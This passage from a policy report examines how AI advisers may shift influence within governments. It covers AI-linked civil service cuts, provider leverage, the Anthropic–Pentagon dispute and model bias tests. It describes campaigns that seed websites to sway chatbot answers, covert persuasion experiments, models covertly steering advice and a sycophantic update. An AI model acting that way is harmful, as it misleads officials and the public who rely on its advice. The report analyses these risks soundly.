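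A ministry that trains analysts it turns out not to need has wasted some salaries, but one that stops training them and turns out to need them could take a decade or more to recover. That is a good reason to keep a core of people who can do the work, even for someone who expects models to become excellent, but a much weaker reason to keep every analyst's job as it is.

Sally Washington, who writes about policy capability for the public service network Apolitical, argues in *Sense making and making sense* that officials must be "intelligent customers" of AI agents. She would treat AI as a team member with clear limits on what it decides, not as an autonomous consultant. Governments had the same ambition when buying consultancy and often failed to meet it. English hospitals with more in-house consulting skill did buy less consultancy.

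### Staff cuts that count on AI

Several governments plan to use the time AI saves to spend less on salaries, and those hours cannot also be used to train analysts.

New Zealand has gone furthest in linking job cuts to AI adoption. In May 2026 its finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the government would cut 8,700 public service jobs by 2029, and criticised the service's slow adoption of AI. The core workforce, about 64,500 earlier this year, would fall to 55,000 and then be capped, as it was until an earlier government lifted a similar cap in 2018.

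The plan's back-office category includes policy analysts, along with managers, lawyers and IT staff. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) examined 16 official documents behind the decision. Officials had warned that reaching 55,000 could worsen the risks to performance and advised allowing two more years. Sir Brian Roche, the public service commissioner, backed the faster timetable and wrote that 55,000 should be a minimum so that the government would capture the full value of AI. The documents contained little detailed modelling of what more AI would cost or save.

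Later reports point to deeper cuts. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Cabinet papers suggested more than 11,000 jobs might go. In October the new ministry for cities, environment, regions and transport proposed cutting 400 roles, a quarter of its workforce, according to a public servants' union (PSA, 2026). In November the commission proposed cutting the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which leads the public service's use of digital technology, from 158 permanent roles to 113. The November figures come from the same union, which opposes the cuts, and were reported in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026). Under the proposal, the seven-month-old agency would move from running digital services to advising other agencies about them.

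The plan's future is uncertain. Staff at the digital agency heard about it four days after a general election that produced no clear winner. Oliver (2026) reported in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* on 30 November that the governing parties needed the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power and that a new government was unlikely before the new year. The Greens have promised to reverse the cuts.

In October the Dutch government announced an AI-led plan to cut 25,000 civil servants, roughly 15% of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. According to The Straits Times, the plan spares the police and defence, but some ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose up to 60% of their staff. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, doubted that the government would meet its target, because it had followed earlier cuts with more hiring. Rehiring doesn't restore the experience of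 the people who left. France, by contrast, has said it won't accept AI that replaces civil servants.

Britain's plans for a smaller civil service start from budgets. Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* reported an estimate that the savings in the 2025 spending review implied an 18% cut in administrative staff, or between 29,000 and 40,000 jobs. The government expected AI and digital services to help, but a Treasury announcement in October 2026 of £16 billion in efficiencies and savings included no figure for AI's contribution. So far staffing has risen, and Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026) reported in June that the full-time equivalent total was at its highest level since 2005.

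Totals can hide large cuts in particular departments. The trade department planned to go from 8,000 staff to 6,500 while moving towards digital and AI-enabled services, according to *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers*, a summary by HW Chamber, a local chamber of commerce. The department's staff use their own version of Redbox to check submissions. Bectu's *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts* (2025) reported a planned 38% cut by March 2026 to the department's group that deals with business. In Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, said its members welcomed AI, but not as a justification for cuts.

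None of these figures measures how many experienced policy analysts a government will lose, which depends on which posts it cuts and how. A department that offers voluntary redundancy may lose the people who find new jobs most easily, often those who know the most. One that stops recruiting keeps its experts for now and looks capable for several years, but trains nobody to replace them.

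## What power model providers have over advice

A ministry with few analysts of its own depends heavily on its model provider, the company or body that trains its AI model and controls access to it. Provider leverage is a provider's ability to change the advice a government gets or the choices it makes, whether or not the provider uses that ability.

There is far more evidence that model providers have leverage over advice than that they use it. When a company retires an old model, thousands of officials may get different recommendations the next day, even though nobody at the company was thinking about their government. A company could also use its leverage deliberately, for example by telling its model to play down the case for taxing technology firms, and an official might see much the same change in either case.

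Several companies can have power over a single conversation. When a British official uses Copilot, another company may have trained the model, while Microsoft writes the default instructions, runs the computers and sets the price.

### Changing the answers

The narrowing that Peter and colleagues measured suggests that a provider's training decisions can affect which options officials hear about. A provider can change answers more quickly by rewriting the default instructions in the model's system prompt, which takes minutes and requires no retraining. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up violence against white farmers in South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. People noticed because the answers were absurd. They would have been less likely to notice an instruction to mention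 compliance costs whenever someone asked about regulating technology, because those answers would have seemed sensible.

A government can check a model in a way that it can't check a consultant, by asking the same question thousands of times. Suppose a ministry suspects that a new version recommends voluntary commitments over regulation more often than the old one did. The number of answers it needs from each version is roughly:

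7.84 × (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of answers that recommend voluntary commitments in the old and new versions. The 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the ministry would need about 1,560 answers from each version, which a computer could collect in an afternoon. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 from each.

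But the ministry has to guess which question to test. It also needs something to compare the answers with, and an older version of the model won't reveal a lean that was there from the start. The ministry has to test through the accounts that officials use, since a provider can instruct the model differently for different customers.

Ordinary updates are more likely than tampering to change a model's advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company admitted its tests had missed the problem, although some testers had felt the model was slightly off. An official who asked about a weak plan that week may have got a more approving answer than she would have a week earlier, with no way of knowing why.

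Organisations that connect their own software to a model can usually choose a fixed version, but providers eventually retire those versions. A ministry could save the model's answers to a few hundred typical questions, then ask the questions again after each change and compare the answers. Without this record, officials who get different advice in October than in March can't tell whether the evidence or the model has changed.

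How a government installs a model also affects who can alter it. American defence agencies used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had no access to the model once it was running in a national security system, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government. Anthropic could shape Claude Gov through training only before delivery.

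### Cutting off access

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported that the order led to calls in Britain for less reliance on American technology. OpenAI's latest models later faced limits too. In July the House of Commons science committee cited both cases as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A provider that is willing to serve a foreign ministry may still have to stop if its own government orders it to.

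The restrictions applied to the newest models, which few ministries can have built much on, and Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable for general use. An order covering older models would do more damage. In November 2026 Computer Weekly reported that ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, ran on American companies' models. The Cabinet Office withheld its plans for losing access to those models. It may have good reason, since a contingency plan can show an adversary which weaknesses to exploit, but outsiders can't judge whether the plans would work.

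The centre of government also does not know exactly what it would lose, since a minister has said, in answer to a parliamentary question, that the government does not centrally track which models departments use. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray answered another question, about a register of AI systems across government, by pointing to the records that departments publish about algorithmic tools (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Those records cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, so they may not include an official's question to a general chatbot.

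The Ministry of Defence gave a similar reply to a freedom of information request. It does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. If a provider withdrew a model, central government would have to ask each department what had stopped working. It would also struggle to notice if a dozen departments' briefs changed in the same way after an update.

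A provider's terms of use can block particular questions even while a government agency keeps its access to the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Officials will notice a refusal, but they may not notice when an answer leaves out sensitive material without saying so, and a public health official could mistake the gap for a lack of evidence.

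Providers can also influence advice through price, though more slowly. Britain wound down Redbox partly because Microsoft had made Copilot free to many departments. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. A cheap offer determines which model officials get used to, and they may keep using it after the offer ends. If the price goes up, finance teams will notice, but they won't be able to see from the bill which options officials stop hearing about when the department moves to a cheaper model.

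### What providers can see

A provider that could read officials' questions might learn of a government's plans before anyone else outside government. If a competition ministry spent a month asking the provider's model how to break up the provider, the company could start lobbying a month earlier. That lobbying would change the outside advice officials receive, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

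Contracts with organisations usually restrict what a provider can do with their text. Claude Gov also had technical limits on Anthropic's access. It recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or directly observe how the defence department used the model. Public services may not always get such protection. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, criticises a lack of transparency about how models store and process data, whether governments build or buy them.

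Officials who use free chatbots on their own devices, as some Australian public servants do, probably have the weakest protection. The provider holds the question, the department has no contract covering it, and nobody else in the department knows it was asked. A ministry that bans chatbots without supplying an alternative could reveal more to providers than one that buys a licence.

Misuse would be very hard to notice. There is no public evidence that a model provider has leaked a government's plans, but there was also none for years after PwC leaked confidential Australian tax plans.

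### Tilting advice in secret

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested something close to a common worry about providers, that a company could secretly train its model to favour a policy and gradually win over thousands of officials. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

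This is good evidence that slipping arguments into everyday conversations is a poor way to change the public's mind. Officials may differ, most obviously because they use chatbots to work on policy. An official drafting a tax reform might discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day for weeks, which few other people do.

Officials also often have to write about a subject they took on a month ago, so they may have no settled view of it, like the people whom partisan models swayed on unfamiliar topics.

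The experiment also measured opinions, and a model can change which options reach a minister without changing anyone's opinion. The 1-point figure doesn't measure how often that would happen.

The 21-point figure may be the more worrying one for governments, because officials often ask a model to argue openly. A minister's office might request the best case for each of two plans. A provider that wanted to favour one plan could do so without hidden persuasion, by training the model to write a brilliant case for it and only a competent one for the other. The official would probably conclude that the favoured plan was better.

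A provider has several reasons to avoid a secret campaign. Employees can leak, outside researchers constantly compare models, and a company caught doing this would lose customers far beyond the government it targeted. Officials also work with colleagues, opponents and lobbyists who will attack a weak argument, and the people in the experiment may not have had such critics. Unintended slants are therefore probably a bigger problem for now than deliberate ones. The safeguards against deliberate slants weaken if colleagues and lobbyists all use the same model.

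### When governments press providers

Governments have leverage over providers too, and the United States has used it most openly. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Contracts must require the provider to pay for removing its model if the government cancels because the model broke the rules. Providers can show they comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

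A rule against hidden slants is reasonable, and disclosing default instructions would help anyone trying to detect one. But the government that buys the advice also decides what counts as neutral, so a provider has a financial reason to avoid answers the current administration would find ideological, including accurate ones. If it avoids them in a model it also sells abroad, foreign officials won't get them either.

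Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, went much further. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

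On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, barring it from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 6 March the defence department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

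Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could get into its software after installation, but later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only justification. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

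The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that disliked the model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk.

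On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

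The dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than advice to ministers, but it shows what power each side had. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in its contract, so its real power was to refuse to sell on other terms. The department could cancel the contract, threaten to force Anthropic to comply, and apply a label that deterred other customers.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Another provider that fears similar treatment might train its models to avoid answers that annoy the government, and officials would get more agreeable advice even though nobody had asked for it. Few governments could have this effect. Google, for example, would lose little revenue if Iceland refused to buy Gemini.

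### Suppliers that also lobby

Model providers want things from the governments they supply, such as contracts, favourable rules on copyright and permission to build data centres. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) examines how large technology companies use this position. It starts from political scientist John Kingdon's well-known model of policymaking, in which problems, possible solutions and politics develop as three separate "streams". Policy changes when the three come together, often after a striking event draws attention to a problem.

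Khanal and colleagues treat the release of ChatGPT as such an event. They argue that the companies use their control over the technology and their political influence to work in every stream at once, helping to define the problem, supply the solution and shape the politics. In their view, the companies do this mainly to serve their own interests, not to promote innovation. The article interprets a single case, so it explains how companies can gain influence but doesn't measure how much they have.

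An AI adviser could strengthen this position. A company's lobbyist might propose a rule to a minister, and the official asked to check it might then consult the same company's model. The minister would think she had an independent assessment. Even without deliberate bias, a model trained on the company's many published papers on AI policy might present the proposal as the standard view. The official could ask a rival's model instead, but that would help little if all the providers want the same thing.

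Providers' interests differ, and they don't always want fewer rules. Anthropic campaigns publicly for AI safety, and the California court treated its criticism of the government as protected speech. A slant towards the provider's interests could therefore favour strict regulation in one company's model and light regulation in another's, which gives officials some reason to compare different models' answers, particularly on AI policy.

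Governments can regulate companies they depend on. They regulate the banks that handle their payments, and Washington took harsh action against Anthropic while its own staff were using Claude. A critic quoted in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* therefore went too far in arguing that the government can't effectively regulate AI companies while building them into its inner workings. But dependence does make strict action harder, and a regulator who expects ministers to worry about their own software may ask for less. Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched power in the cloud market, and chose voluntary commitments over binding rules. It may have had other reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much the state's own reliance on the companies mattered.

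### Switching and running models in-house

A government's threat to leave limits a provider's leverage only if the government can carry it out. In June 2026, about three months after the removal order, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department was about two-thirds of the way through its move off Anthropic's systems, according to MeriTalk. The department had a president's order, huge resources and repeated offers of help from Anthropic. Most governments would have none of these advantages.

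Moving officials from one chatbot to another is much easier than rebuilding software that analyses intelligence. Redbox's developers, for instance, could in principle have replaced the commercial model it ran on. The companies that hold a department's documents, email and logins are harder to leave. About 95% of British public bodies bought services from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, according to The Next Web (2026), and the share rises to 99% if software that runs on those companies' platforms is included. A department that disliked Copilot's answers might find another model within a week and still depend on Microsoft for its documents, email and logins.

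Switching from one American company to another also would not protect a government from a US government order that covers them all. Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven tools use American models, so this may be a more serious weakness for it than reliance on any one firm.

A government can avoid some of a provider's power by downloading a model and running it on computers it controls. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes data scientists at Britain's trade department doing this. If the whole system runs in-house, the provider can't update the model, withdraw it, raise its price or read the questions. But the government has to pay for the hardware and find staff to maintain the system, and the model will fall behind newer ones unless it is replaced. Small ministries, which have the least choice of adviser, would find this hardest.

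Running a model in-house doesn't undo its training. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the political vocabulary of a question swayed downloadable models more easily than closed ones. A ministry that switched to a downloadable model could free itself from a provider but get answers that depend more on how it words its questions. A working in-house model is still useful as a reserve, because it limits the harm a provider can do by cutting off access.

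### Whether a national model shares the government's views

Some governments want to go further and develop "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under national control. This could secure access, but supporters sometimes assume that a model made at home will also reflect the government's views. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) used United Nations votes to test a version of that assumption.

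He gave four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without unanimous support between 1946 and 2025. He told them to judge the content without representing any country, and to answer only "support", "abstain" or "oppose". He then compared their answers with more than 840,000 votes cast by countries. His main method places countries and models on a single line, and gives most weight to resolutions that clearly divide one group of countries from another. The distances below are in standard deviations and cover 2001 to 2025.

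| Model | Supported, of all resolutions | Supported, where the US voted no and China and Russia yes | Distance from the US | Nearest permanent member of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 2.41 | Russia |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | 2.27 | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | 2.01 | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | 1.46 | France |

All four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member, although three of them are American. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, was closest to France. Chupilkin concludes that nobody can infer a model's position from who owns it, and that governments should test models on the kinds of decision they will inform.

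The result doesn't mean that American models share Russia's aims. In 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. All four models supported it, as did Russia and China, while the United States voted against. The text condemns hunger, which gives a model asked only about its content little reason to oppose it. An American diplomat also considers the clauses on trade and technology transfer, and whether the Assembly should define such a right at all.

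The ranking also depends on the method. Chupilkin calculated a simpler score as well, which averages 1 for each vote where a model and a country agree, 0.75 where only one abstains, and 0 where they vote on opposite sides. On this score the three American models are closest to China, not Russia, mainly because China supports about 85% of these resolutions and the models also support most of them. DeepSeek's lowest score is with China. The distance between the American models and the United States appears on both measures.

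The test is a rough guide to policy advice for other reasons too. Every resolution had already passed, so the models never saw the proposals that the Assembly rejected. Each model answered one English prompt once, in one word, and the models date from 2025. A ministry might tell its own system which government it serves, and Fu and colleagues found that a political persona in the system prompt changes a model's starting position. Chupilkin's numbers describe the models without such instructions, which is how an official would use them in an ordinary chatbot.

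A model that disagrees with national policy can be more useful than one that agrees, for example to a foreign minister whose department is already full of people defending the government's position. Problems arise when an official assumes that a model built at home reflects national policy, or that a model with no stated country has no position, and passes on its answer as neutral.

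## Who is likely to gain and lose influence

An official who passes on a model's answer as neutral gives some influence to the company that trained the model, the people whose reports the answer drew on, and the colleague who set the model up in her department. She keeps some herself because she chose the question. The forecast below covers roughly the next five years.

1. Ministers and officials use AI advisers at the points where someone lists the options or summarises the evidence.
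2. People who handle the advice later seldom put back what the AI adviser left out.
3. What AI advisers leave out follows a pattern.
4. Influence therefore moves towards those who shape an AI adviser's inputs, its settings and the questions people ask it.

### How well the argument holds

There is good evidence that officials use AI for these tasks, but little on how many of their briefs it affects. Consult groups consultation responses, and Peter Kyle received a list of options he had not asked for. But *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) found that AI use in British departments was far patchier than ministers' rhetoric suggested. In February the government told the House of Lords that it did not know what share of its answers to written questions officials research or draft with AI (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). The premise that officials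 rely on AI for advice would fail if logs showed that they mostly used it to take minutes and correct grammar.

The claim that omissions go uncaught has the least direct evidence, because nobody has tracked one through a department to see whether anyone caught it. The nearest evidence comes from the Home Office, which uses an AI tool to summarise asylum claimants' cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, reported in October that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that spot checks had found a higher error rate than the pilot. The 0.3% figure would not include any corrections caseworkers may make when they read the file.

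More people usually review policy papers than asylum files. Other departments comment on important proposals, and lobbyists and opposition politicians attack them later. If these people regularly restored missing options, the premise would be false. Automated checks are unlikely to restore them. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews British departments' impact assessments, explained that its AI can check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's method, but not whether its assumptions are defensible.

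Losing colleagues' corrections can do more damage than an AI model's own omissions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before AI, officials left a workable option off 40% of their lists, and colleagues who read the lists later put it back half the time. The minister would miss the option in 20% of cases. Now suppose AI writes half the lists and leaves the option off 60% of those. The option is then missing from 50% of all lists, and the minister misses it in 25% of cases. If colleagues also start consulting the same model, and so put the option back only a quarter of the time, the minister misses it in 37.5% of cases.

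There is fairly strong evidence that omissions by AI models follow a pattern. Models favour text that is free and widely published, and their training narrows the solutions they propose. The effect on a particular brief is less clear, because models adapt their answers to the user's views on some questions but not on others. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models steer advice towards their own opinions, sometimes covertly. Grok 4.6, for example, argued against large-scale government cancellation of student debt whether users leaned towards it or against it. Whoever words the question gains influence when a model's answer follows the user's view; otherwise, the company that trained the model does.

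The pattern would matter less if each model, or each new version, left out different options, because an option missing from one brief would appear in the next. Few studies have tested this on real spending choices, according to *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how four models divide social budgets in Spain and Germany.

Even if all three premises hold, an omission only reduces the influence of the people left out. Others gain influence only if they can affect what the model uses, and organisations are trying to do so. In August 2026 the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published at least 100 reports about Israel and Palestine in just over a week, none with a named author. Its website carried a small disclaimer that a firm called Piro had created it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think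 tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Piro received $900,000 from the Israeli government and advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Its co-founder described the work as putting accurate facts on the public record.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) described another team working for Israel, which built nine websites and tested them on its own imitation AI platform. The team found that AI platforms were most likely to pick up information based on solid sources. That favors careful research, but also anything that resembles it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts in what it called a pro-Russia operation, which promoted a think tank with misattributed academic research.

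Officials can use AI in ways that range from pasting a document into a chat window to having a statistical model map a whole archive. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, analysed 63 United Nations documents using four AI methods. Leam (2026) explains in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that they found no technical criterion for choosing a method. Whoever chooses the method therefore also shapes the evidence, even in a department that treats the choice as a job for the IT team.

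### Forecasts for each group

The confidence ratings below are judgements about the direction of each change. Nobody has measured its size.

| Group | Likely change in influence | Confidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers and their private offices | Ministers gain; private offices lose some control over what ministers read | Medium | Ministers keep asking chatbots themselves |
| Permanent officials | Most lose; experienced specialists may gain | Medium | Specialists have time to rework drafts |
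| Finance ministries and central units | Gain | Low to medium | They choose the tools and templates that departments use |
| Consultants | Lose on analysis; hold steady or gain on carrying out policy | Medium | Departments can do the analysis themselves |
| Think tanks and lobbyists | Frequent publishers of free material gain; others lose | Medium | Officials use tools that search the open web |
| Academics | Their findings travel further; they advise less in person | Low | Models can reach the research |
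| Front-line staff and local groups | Lose | Medium to high | Nobody makes a point of asking them |
| Parliaments and oppositions | Gain a little | Low | They can get the government's data |
| Model providers | Gain leverage | High | Governments keep relying on a few companies |

Ministers gain influence mainly because they can frame a question before their officials see it. AlgorithmWatch cites a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster as further evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas. Aides who word the prompts may also gain influence. In November Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech Prime Minister Andy Burnham was about to give in Cardiff, but that nobody had used its suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026)).

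Under the 1854 report that led to Britain's permanent civil service, officials were to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers, according to the Institute for Government. Much of that influence came from writing the first draft of a paper. According to a prediction in Computer Weekly, policymakers will add value by editing a model's first draft and adding their own, sometimes more radical, ideas. Specialists can overturn a draft this way, but officials who took on the subject a month ago will mostly tidy the wording.

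Central units could gain influence by building the AI tools that the rest of government uses. The Regulatory Policy Committee has considered training an AI system on its past opinions and letting analysts across government submit assessments for automated feedback. It acknowledged that the system might only learn to reproduce the committee's house style more convincingly. Either way, the committee's preferences would enter papers before any member read them. The Treasury has set up an outside group to advise on expanding the use of AI in government, whose members include IBM, Faculty AI and the Tony Blair Institute, according to Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*. The main reason to doubt that central units will gain influence this way is that Britain's central government does not even track which models departments use.

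Consultants seem to expect the change in their own work. In *AI-powered government*, written for PA Consulting, Parsons, Kolade and colleagues argue that AI has made analysis and ideas easy to produce, so government's main difficulty is now delivering policy. The reasoning is sound, though PA has an interest in the claim because it sells help with delivery. If the firms are right, they will have less say over which policy a minister chooses and more over how it works in practice.

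A citation in an AI answer does less for lobbyists than Everything-PR's *GEO for Public Affairs* claims. It tells them that an AI answer names two or three sources and that whoever gets the citation "shapes the policy frame". The survey *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026) found that British think tank analysts were still developing their own proposals. It also found some concern that their organisations lacked concrete rules for using AI.

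Academics offer government plenty of research. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026), based partly on interviews with more than 30 officials, academics and others, found that universities had launched many initiatives that government had not always been able to use. A chatbot could help officials find relevant research, though it can't give them access to paywalled articles. In a survey reported in Civil Service World's *Civil servants use LSE research most often, study finds*, nearly 5% of officials had no access to academic sources. But an official who gets a usable summary has less reason to telephone the author, who might have warned that the result no longer holds.

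Front-line staff stand to lose influence because much of what they know is never recorded as data. *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British anti-poverty charity, gives the example of a care organisation that counts its visits to a vulnerable patient but knows little about whether the patient feels safe or respected. Medaglia adds that AI tools may give too much weight to digitally skilled groups when governments consult the public. Better design could reverse this. He describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which an AI system did better than human mediators at writing statements of a group's shared opinion, and still included minority criticisms. But those participants had been asked for their views, and such statements would leave out the views of a benefits adviser whom nobody consults.

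Members of parliament can now use AI to get a quick analysis of a bill without a large staff. But opposition parties still lack the government's unpublished figures. The government also does not record when it uses AI to answer their questions, so they can't tell whether officials or AI produced the answers.

### What earlier changes in advice suggest

Since the 1980s, ministers in many countries have brought in more political aides and consultants. The political scientist Patrick Diamond argues that the growing number of advisory bodies in Whitehall marginalised the civil service. This supports the forecast in one respect, since officials lost influence through many separate decisions about whom to hire or consult, without anyone abolishing their role. But the same forecast may not fit every government. Craft and Halligan found that such changes varied even among countries with similar traditions.

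Aides and consultants had known employers, whereas an AI adviser can blend a lobbyist's claim and a statistician's finding into one paragraph without showing the source of either. Hiring people also took money and usually a senior person's approval, which slowed the shift to relying on them. Australian officials, by contrast, were using free chatbots on their own phones before anyone senior had approved it.

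Internet search is a closer precedent because it spread in a similar way. Caroline Wood of the University of Oxford surveyed 132 British policymakers for a report described in CIPR's *Search engines most used sources of information for policy makers*. When they needed evidence, 79% used search engines nearly always or often. Reports from think tanks, charities, campaign groups and learned societies came next, at 58%. Officials also searched the web for research their own departments had commissioned. The *Missing Evidence* inquiry, reported by LocalGov, found that only 4 of 24 departments kept a database of such research.

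Internet search helped organisations that published their own reports for free. Weldon, in *Making internet research easier*, describes the growing role of this "grey literature", which appears outside commercial and academic publishing. Think tanks' reports came to count for more because they were easy to find, not because any government decided they should. AI advisers seem likely to extend that advantage.

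But search engines did not end officials' reliance on colleagues and other sources. *The Use of Research Evidence in Public Health Decision Making Processes*, a review of earlier studies, lists nine sources that senior Australian health officials named, including the internet (Google in particular), experts, consultants, internal expertise and policymakers elsewhere. In research on policy staff summarised by The Social Care Elf, a workplace culture that valued research strongly influenced whether staff used academic work.

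Search also left the reader to choose among the results. *Use of research evidence varied*, a study of American efforts to let pharmacists prescribe, found that people most often used sources that they could find with a search engine and recognised from their professional lives. Readers can pick out the names they recognise on a page of results because each result has a name beside it. In a chatbot's answer, the names are often just small links after a sentence, and a reader may never look at them. This is the main reason to expect AI advisers to change more than search did.

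### If analytical skill spreads

A more hopeful forecast is that AI will help groups that could never afford analysts, such as small states, opposition parties and poorly funded charities. Some of this is already happening. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him and missed his interest in small businesses. He published questions and answers on his campaign website, which required no consultant or advertising budget, and the chatbots' answers improved, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

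Lloyd had little competition, though, since few other people write about him. A tenants' group that opposes a rent policy has to compete with landlords, banks and ministries that publish far more.

The tenants' group also has to compete for readers' time. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026) reported that roughly one email in two at one Labour MP's office is now written at least partly with AI. A caseworker there told the Guardian that such emails take longer to read and answer, according to InternetUA. Suppose a policy team has time to read 200 submissions closely. If 400 arrive, the tenants' group has an even chance of a close reading. If AI helps people send 2,000, its chance falls to one in ten, even if its submission is much better than before. The team will probably ask a model to summarise the rest.

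Small states and individual legislators will probably gain influence from AI advisers, because they mainly need help understanding the advice they receive. A country negotiating with a lender benefits from that help no matter how many other countries also have it. Charities and community groups seem less likely to gain, because their difficulty is getting a minister's attention.

### If relationships still decide

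The most serious challenge to this report's argument is that ministers listen to people they know and trust, with or without AI. Spotlight on Corruption, a British nonprofit, sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies about "AI growth zones", where the government wants large data centres. It found that ministers and senior officials shaping the policy had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). The government says it welcomes environmental groups' views. Such an imbalance can arise without AI, and a chatbot that listed every environmental objection might not have corrected it.

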